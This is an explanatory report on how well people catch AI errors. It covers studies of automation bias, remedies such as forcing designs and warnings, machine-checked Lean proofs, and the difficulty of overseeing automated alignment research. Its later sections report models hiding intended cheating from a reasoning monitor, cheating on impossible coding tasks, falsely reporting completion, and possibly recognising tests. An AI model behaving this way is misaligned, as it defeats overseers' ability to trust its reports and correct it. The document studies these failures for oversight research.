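### Finding errors in research and in court files

AI help can also make people worse at finding errors in other people's work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned researchers to 103 small teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code and data. Some teams had no AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to do everything through ChatGPT without reading the paper or the code themselves.

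| | No AI (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as the teams without AI, but found fewer than half as many major errors. The 2024 meta-analysis found that pairs tend to do best when the person is the stronger partner. The people seem to have been the stronger partners here, so this result goes against that pattern.

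The gap in major errors may be smaller than it looks. The number found varied greatly among the teams without AI, and those that used Stata, a statistics program, found far more than everyone else. When Brodeur and colleagues instead measured the share of known errors that teams missed, they found no clear difference between the teams without AI and the AI-assisted teams. All the teams did badly, missing 85% of the known errors on average. Participants also became co-authors however well they did, so some may have been happy to leave the work to ChatGPT.

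AI help improved accuracy in a study of default judgments, which courts issue when someone being sued doesn't respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt cases from Los Angeles against seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. They did half of the 408 reviews with an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and quoted the passages behind each recommendation. The assistant raised their average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they took per requirement by 26%.

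Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so students would have done almost as well by copying every recommendation. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences could be due to chance.

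The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they did more than copy it. But they also accepted some mistakes that students without the assistant avoided, which offset part of the benefit. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which a creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 for students without help. The time limit may have widened that gap, because the website marked any case unfinished after ten minutes as satisfactory, which would have made the slower group miss more errors. Court staff have about four minutes per case, so the assistant might help them more, or they might check its quotations less carefully.

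The two studies' results probably differ partly because the court assistant's advice was easier to check. A student only had to read the quoted line, whereas a researcher who asked ChatGPT about some code still had to understand it. The court assistant was also better at the task than the students were, and *AutoAnalysis* found that AI helps people most when it is better at the task than they are.

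### Sending each case to one or the other

If people combine their own judgement with an AI's so badly, it may be better for an organisation to send each case to either the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) lists several versions of this idea, including "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to hand over to a person.

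Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out, for one lung finding, which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. The AI alone did best when its estimate strongly indicated that the finding was absent, and radiologists did better when its estimate was uncertain. Even if missing the finding was extremely harmful, the best policy sent only 51% of cases to a radiologist, and most of those to a radiologist who could not see the AI's estimate. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, this policy could reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about half the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists had combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence correctly, the best policy would have sent many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

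These are calculations, not results from a hospital that tried the policy. Agarwal and colleagues warn that routing could change how radiologists behave, because they would come to expect difficult cases. Nobody would check the AI's answer when it is confident but wrong. On the safety-related tasks, the routing methods tested did not consistently improve accuracy.

The largest test of routing in practice is the Swedish trial MASAI. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with ordinary double reading or with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, which is why the radiologists had 44% less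 reading to do.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
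| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University, which ran the trial, describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers. But the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they showed that screening with AI was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

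The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman.

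MASAI also can't show whether radiologists and AI together beat either alone, because no group used only AI. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. By the trial's criterion, neither option was worse than two radiologists at finding cancers.

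Routing may also help by changing how common cancer is in each pile. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* studied the same software and found that 87% of the cancers found at screening had received the top score. If that was also true in MASAI, about one in 18 of the mammograms that two radiologists read contained a cancer they could find, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so this difference alone may have led radiologists to find more of the cancers in the first pile and miss more of those in the second.

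### How far newer models may change the results

Most of these experiments tested AI systems that are now old. The chest X-ray classifier dates from 2019, and the research teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could each reproduce a large share of the findings in a set of 221 tasks, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). The 37% success rate of the AI-led teams is therefore weak evidence about today's models. But reproducing a result is easier than noticing that the code behind it is wrong, so the comparison of major errors needs to be repeated with current models.

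Better models should help people more, but they also leave fewer errors for people to correct, which makes them harder to improve on. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably covers few of the strongest models of 2026.

People will keep an advantage longer where they know something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did when they could read the patient's history. The radiologists' advantage would shrink if the AI could read the history too.

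Better software doesn't necessarily help with the cases people find hardest. A newer version of the mammography software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the old version. But it gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Under MASAI's rules, a second reader would see more of the cancers that radiologists already find, but no more of the ones they miss.

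## What raises the share of errors caught?

The simplest way to raise the catch rate is to make reviewers more suspicious, but that also raises the wrongful correction rate. If a remedy raises the two rates by Δ*c* and Δ*f*, and *e* is again the base rate of error, the remedy lowers the total number of errors only if

*e* · Δ*c* > (1 − *e*) · Δ*f*

If a system errs 5% of the time, a remedy that raises the catch rate by ten percentage points does more harm than good once it raises the wrongful correction rate by more than about half a point. Many tests report only the errors caught, so they can't show whether reviewers got better at telling right from wrong or just rejected answers more often.

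### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to look for evidence that supports it. If they have to write down their own answer first, they will at least notice when the two disagree.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies, including one on medical diagnosis that compared seeing the AI's answer first with making one's own judgment first. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made its wrong answers more persuasive. People who judged first sometimes kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Since each order makes a different kind of error more likely, the better order depends partly on how often the AI is wrong.

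The best randomised trial on professionals found no clear difference between seeing the AI's analysis first and answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a gap that could be due to chance. The doctors who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. But the trial can't show which order helps people catch mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors mostly gained by agreeing with it.

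In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An organisation that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore hide the person's answer from it.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also gives only partial protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the radiographers and students all answered first, but their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong (9.6 for the students alone) and rose by 13.4 points when it was right.

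The main drawback is that the reviewer has to repeat the whole task. Doctors who went first took only about a minute longer per case in Everett and colleagues' trial, but the written cases were short. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, gave American Banker the example of an AI that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

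### Controlling what forensic examiners see first

Forensic laboratories can apply the same idea to evidence. In a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner has to document any later changes to that record. A colleague holds back information that the comparison doesn't require, such as a confession.

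A 2015 study by Ulery and colleagues compared the features that 170 fingerprint examiners marked on one print before and after they saw the second. Examiners had changed their marks in about 90% of the comparisons they declared a match. Most of these changes were presumably harmless, since nearly all the matches were correct. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. If examiners record their marks before they see the second print, a supervisor can spot that pattern.

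Researchers have documented bias in forensic work far more often than they have tested remedies for it. Controlling the order in which examiners see evidence plausibly prevents some false matches, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The procedure requires some extra paperwork and time from the colleague who filters the information.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also build a pause into the software. Such a "cognitive forcing function" interrupts people's habit of accepting the first plausible answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it can be a checklist or a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis.

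In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs and analysed results from 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Under the three designs, others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

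| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though people without the AI did much better on the same meals. The differences between the designs were not significant, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as making people commit to an answer.

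However, overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good suggestions. The averages in the table imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. That difference is small and may be due to chance. If these estimates are right, forcing lowers the total number of errors only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, forcing would prevent about ten errors per 1,000 answers but cause nearly 50 new ones where the AI was right.

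Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists forcing among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

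People also dislike being slowed down. Buçinca's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones, and the more someone liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chooses its review software by staff preference could easily pick the version that lets the most errors through.

### Explaining the AI's answer

An AI's explanation often just makes its answer more convincing, though it should help reviewers if it reveals a flaw in the AI's reasoning. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve their decisions or reduce automation bias. In one study they reviewed, radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the areas of a mammogram that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to make radiologists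 report disease that wasn't there, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas.

Other studies in the review tried several formats of explanation, but none significantly improved how well people spotted wrong advice. Very simple explanations did the most harm in one experiment, and complex ones overloaded people in another. Only some of the 35 studies tested explanations, and the review left out conference papers, which include much of the computer science research on this subject. But a much larger 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

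Explanations seem to help when they make errors easy to find. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. The court assistant's quotations probably met that condition. A heatmap doesn't meet it, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the highlighted spot is a tumour. An explanation that is easy to check could help people catch more errors without rejecting more correct work, because it gives them better evidence.

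### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Warnings cost almost nothing to add, and many AI products already carry one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments, the first with students and the others with online volunteers. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A fictitious AI labelled 60 samples and got all 10 samples of one kind wrong.

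| Experiment | Message | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 87% |
| | "80% correct" | 80% |
| | None | 71% |
| 2 (198 volunteers) | General warning | 83% |
| | None | 70% |
| 3 (165 volunteers with AI) | General warning | 68% |
| | None | 65% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, which used the same message and task. Another 78 people in the third experiment got 96% of the same samples right without the AI, so even the warned participants made many mistakes because of the AI's advice.

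Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. They also argue that warnings stop people from copying the AI's mistakes after the AI is turned off. In their third experiment, warned participants then misclassified 15% of the samples the AI used to get wrong, and unwarned participants misclassified 24%, but this difference was not significant either.

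The students who saw a warning did not reject noticeably more of the AI's correct labels, probably because the task was easy and anyone who looked properly could see which colour was more common. If a radiologist can't tell whether a faint shadow is a tumour, a warning can only make them more suspicious.

The content of a warning may also matter. Romeo and Conti describe a study of hiring decisions in which telling people about possible AI errors made them check more thoroughly, and those who checked more made better decisions. Reminding people that they were responsible for the outcome had no significant effect on how much they checked.

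### Planting errors in live work

The false threats that airports project into luggage images are also meant to keep screeners alert. The software shows screeners afterwards which threats were projected, so they get feedback they would almost never get from real bombs. In principle, an organisation could do the same with AI output. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests that banks put occasional errors into the work their reviewers check and share the results anonymously with the team.

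Suppose a reviewer checks 50 outputs a day from a system that errs 1% of the time. Planting one error a day would triple the number of errors the reviewer meets, from one to three every two days, and add about 2% to the checking. But if the reviewer caught about half of the 20 errors planted in a month, their estimated catch rate would still be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

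There is little evidence that planting errors makes people catch more real ones. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues interrupted long searches for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback on every answer. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, but mainly because they became more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose as well. That trade-off is better for a luggage screener, because a flagged bag can be checked again, than for a reviewer whose verdict is final.

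Professional screeners see projected threats at realistic rates every day, but a good hit rate on those images can't show how they would have done without them. When Evans and colleagues mixed extra cancers into radiologists' ordinary work, the radiologists still missed 30% of them, so adding a few targets without feedback may not be enough. Planting errors in AI output also creates a risk that the organisation will send a client a mistake it made on purpose, unless it removes every planted error that reviewers miss.

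### Practising without the machine

Occasionally working without the AI could keep reviewers' skills fresh and their attention on the task. The best direct evidence concerns attention. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, those people caught more of the automation's failures than people whose system had stayed on throughout. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual period probably helped by making people look at the gauges again.

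Nobody seems to have run a trial in which professionals regularly work without AI to stay good at checking it. The closest recent experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), was on learners. In it, 704 people practised fractions online, most with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer, and raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by about 50%. Offering participants points for doing more of the work themselves did not change either outcome.

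This suggests that people may practise more if they can see how little they practise. It doesn't show that they would catch more of an AI's errors, and professionals with deadlines may care less about learning than people who signed up for a maths exercise.

If AI halves the time a case takes, doctors who do one case in ten without it for practice add about 10% to their total workload. Patients treated without the AI might also get slightly worse care, although their results would show how well the doctor still works alone.

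### Sending people only selected cases

An automated checker can handle the cases where human review is least likely to help, as the classifier that screens a coding agent's commands does. But people don't necessarily check better when they have fewer cases to review. In Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, people who reviewed 10 actions instead of 18 blocked no more of the harmful ones.

Another approach is for the AI to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each. One group saw all the predictions. In the other group, the software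 replaced the wrong ones with the message "the model defers to you". These are the results for the conditions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction:

| | No AI | AI's wrong predictions shown | AI deferred to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

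Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still left out necessary ones as often as when the predictions were shown. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Clinicians who had used AI tools at work seemed to avoid this mistake, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

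A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide. The AI also made at least one error in half the cases it advised on, far more than most hospitals would accept.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on working professionals. The study followed 119 radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme, where screening finds cancer in about six women in 1,000. AI software labels the least suspicious mammograms "normal", and the radiologist then reads each mammogram without further help. If they clear one that the software rates as highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts them to look again.

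Radiologists saw this alert for only 2,233 of the 260,739 women screened with the software. They accepted the alert for 1,077 women, 204 of whom turned out to have cancer. Two radiologists read most mammograms, so the other one might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Researchers would have to follow the other 1,156 women for years to learn how often radiologists wrongly dismissed an alert.

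After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women with the software (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), so they didn't find the extra cancers just by recalling more women. But about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were very early ones confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous. The trial wasn't randomised, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

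The "normal" label also changed how radiologists spent their time. They typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram with the label and 30 seconds on one that was neither labelled normal nor flagged as highly suspicious. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women whose mammograms had the label, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 64 among the other women. It makes sense to spend longer on mammograms without the label, but radiologists are then less likely to notice a cancer that the software has wrongly labelled "normal".

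Selecting cases can also move work to someone else. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that when the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI, disagreements that needed arbitration rose by 38%. In the paper's own experiment, second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague, but final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because its first opinions included more false alarms.

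### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Best evidence | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | 70 doctors, no planted errors | Not measured | Not measured | Repeating the task |
| Controlling the order of forensic evidence | 170 examiners, but no test of the remedy itself | Unknown | Unknown | Paperwork and a colleague's time |
| Forcing designs | 199 online workers, AI wrong 25% of the time | 27%, up from 8% | Probably somewhat more | Delay and annoyance |
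| Explanations | Review of 35 studies, some with professionals | More only if the explanation is easy to check | Varies | Misplaced trust |
| Warnings | Students and online volunteers, AI wrong 17% of the time | 3 to 16 points more | Little change in an easy task | Almost none |
| Planted errors | Laboratory searches for rare targets | More | More | Extra checking, and the risk that a planted error escapes |
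| Practice without the machine | Flight simulation | More | Unknown | Slower work |
| Selected cases with alerts | 119 radiologists at real cancer rates, not randomised | About 18% more cancers found | No more recalls | Less attention to cases labelled normal |

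## Can people check AI work that exceeds their own ability?

The remedies discussed so far help reviewers who could find an error if they looked in the right place. A radiologist who has cleared a mammogram can often see the tumour once an alert marks it. But AI systems now produce work that none of their reviewers could have done, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. Showing reviewers where to look doesn't help if they can't understand the work.

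### Is checking easier than producing?

Many plans for supervising very capable AI assume that people can check work they couldn't have produced. In some cases they clearly can. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying primes in order takes 23 attempts, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

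John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample of problems. NP contains only problems with quickly checkable solutions, so checking always looks easy there. Outside NP, checking can be harder than generating. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A lawyer can slip a loophole into a long contract in a minute, and the other side may need days to find it.

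A claim that something is wrong is also easier to check than a claim that nothing is. If an AI reports that a paper ignores an important earlier study, a reviewer can look the study up, but to confirm a report that the paper ignores nothing important, the reviewer would have to know the whole field. AI reviewers also have trouble noticing what is missing. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every system missed were all deletions.

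Oversight depends on whether the reviewer can check the work, and checking may be too hard even if it is easier than producing the work. Suppose checking research always takes a tenth of the effort of producing it. If a team of AI agents does 20 years' worth of research in a week, its reviewer has two years of checking to do. More time doesn't always help, because someone who could never have found an argument may also be unable to follow it, however long they spend on it.

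### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case because people can hand most of the checking to a simple program. As Mehta describes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mathematicians or AI agents rewrite a proof as code in a language such as Lean. A program called a proof assistant then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and the steps before it. This takes no insight, and the program checks every line equally thoroughly.

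The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks unchanged. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI company Axiom Math, about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

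People had found it hard to tell whether the original proof was finished. Daniel Gorenstein, one of the leading mathematicians, announced in 1983 that it was, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). But the proof had a gap, which other mathematicians closed only in 2004, with a further 1,221 pages.

The Lean version exposed more errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The most notable error, in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had stood for nearly 40 years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they reached the same result by another route, so the classification itself is correct.

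This shows that a faulty argument can survive for decades in work that a whole field relies on, and that a machine check can find it. It doesn't give a catch rate for mathematicians, because nobody counted the errors they had fixed before the agents started. Probably few people have read all 15,000 pages closely, either.

### What people still have to check

A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Suppose someone writing it in the proof assistant Lean mistakenly gives the condition as "*n* is greater than 2 and less than 3". No whole number meets that condition, so the statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

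For Fermat's theorem this check is easy. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that when Anthropic's agents produced a proof of about 13 million lines in September 2026, a separate program confirmed that their statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's standard library. In a second run, which took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours, people gave the agents the theorem and 59 intermediate results to prove, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). A mistake in one of those 59 could have wasted the agents' time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because Lean still had to accept every step of the proof. People therefore only had to get the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses right.

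The statement is much harder to check when the subject has no short, agreed formulation. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, the half that asks whether equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces are mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the actual problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" a 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary language.

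So people can responsibly accept a proof they can't follow, which is about as close as anyone has come to checking work beyond their own ability. The physicists still needed expert judgement to compare the code with the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts miss a mistake in a formal statement, although researchers could easily plant some to find out.

The checking program can also be wrong. Mereja mentions that in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's core briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem. A second, independently written checker would probably catch most such bugs.

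Some software can be checked in the same way. Mehta mentions French researchers who used formal methods to find bugs in a program that calculates family benefits. But somebody first has to turn the rules into exact statements, and rules written for people leave room for interpretation. Diagnoses and essay marks usually can't be checked this way because there is no formal statement to prove.

### The argument that safety research is especially hard to check

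Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, is near the other end of the scale. AI companies hope that AI agents will do a growing share of this research, since people may not keep up with the systems they are trying to make safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

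Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI agents and people together estimate how likely the next, more capable AI is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the developer releases that AI and uses it to assess its successor. They fear that the estimate could look convincing but be wrong. They support their argument with examples rather than an experiment, and some of its steps are stronger than others.

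Hard-to-supervise tasks are those that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph isn't one of them, because people do it reliably even without an exact rule. An example is deciding what an honesty test reveals about a future AI. Researchers can't put the AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as its answers in artificial tests, and then judge how far the results carry over.

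Such tasks almost certainly exist, but it is less clear whether human judgement on them is *systematically* flawed. Averaging the opinions of ten researchers removes much of the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but makes them more confident in any mistake they share. Bowkis and colleagues give a good example of a shared mistake, the belief widespread among nineteenth-century physicists that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. However, a few historical examples can't establish how common such mistakes are.

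### Training for approval

If developers train an AI system by rewarding outputs that look right to people, training removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an AI makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes exactly the errors reviewers caught, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain.

| | Before training | After training |
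|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Catch rate for the errors that remain | 50% | 18% |
| Errors that get past reviewers | 50 | 41 |

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their catch rate falls by almost two-thirds. Anyone who assumed it was still 50% would badly underestimate how many errors remain. Fewer errors still get through than before, so training is worthwhile on these assumptions. Training makes the output worse only if it also teaches the AI to produce new errors that look right.

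There is some evidence that training on human-style feedback can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models this way and asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers from the trained models more often than from the untrained ones, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have done better.

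In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues used one AI model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. When they penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Although the reviewer was an AI, the result fits the same pattern, since the training removed the signs of cheating more effectively than the cheating itself.

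More recent models still misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. The tasks were chosen because they couldn't be completed honestly, so these figures don't show how often the models mislead people in ordinary work. They also don't show that training for human approval caused the behavior.

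### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared ones

AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a deception test in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the AI taking the test can tell that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name.

This is probably the weakest step. A mistake that the reviewer would never make can be easier to spot, and a reviewer whose errors differ from the AI's is more useful than one who shares them. In the tests on safety-related tasks, people's errors overlapped less with an AI's than another AI's did. But invented references are very unlike human mistakes, and they still got past the reviewers at a leading AI conference. Once people know about a kind of mistake, they can search for it, often with software, so each kind is most dangerous when it first appears.

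The argument about correlated evidence is stronger. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new AI has hidden goals, and each of ten research papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how AI systems behave, they may provide no more evidence than a single paper. The odds then fall only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A conclusion that treats the papers as independent could therefore be far too confident even if each paper, taken alone, is sound.

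Bowkis and colleagues accept that human scientists share assumptions too, but they expect the problem to be worse with AI, because thousands of agents may be copies of one model. Developers could reduce the overlap by using models from several companies, though those models learn from much of the same text. Nobody has measured how correlated the conclusions of AI-written safety research are, so the size of the effect is unknown.

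### No second attempt

Most sciences can tolerate poor individual judgement because later results correct it. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake, which Bowkis and colleagues argue could be catastrophic.

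This step depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. They can safely study failures in today's models, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many of these failures are easy to catch because models often write out what they intend to do. Developers will get plenty of warning if failures grow gradually more serious, but they may get none if a new model behaves well in every test because it has learned to recognise tests.

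Bowkis and colleagues add that some solutions may rest on arguments that no person can follow. The physicists in the Yang–Mills case dealt with this problem by relying on Lean, but nobody knows how to write "this AI has no hidden goals" as a formal statement.

### The more hopeful case

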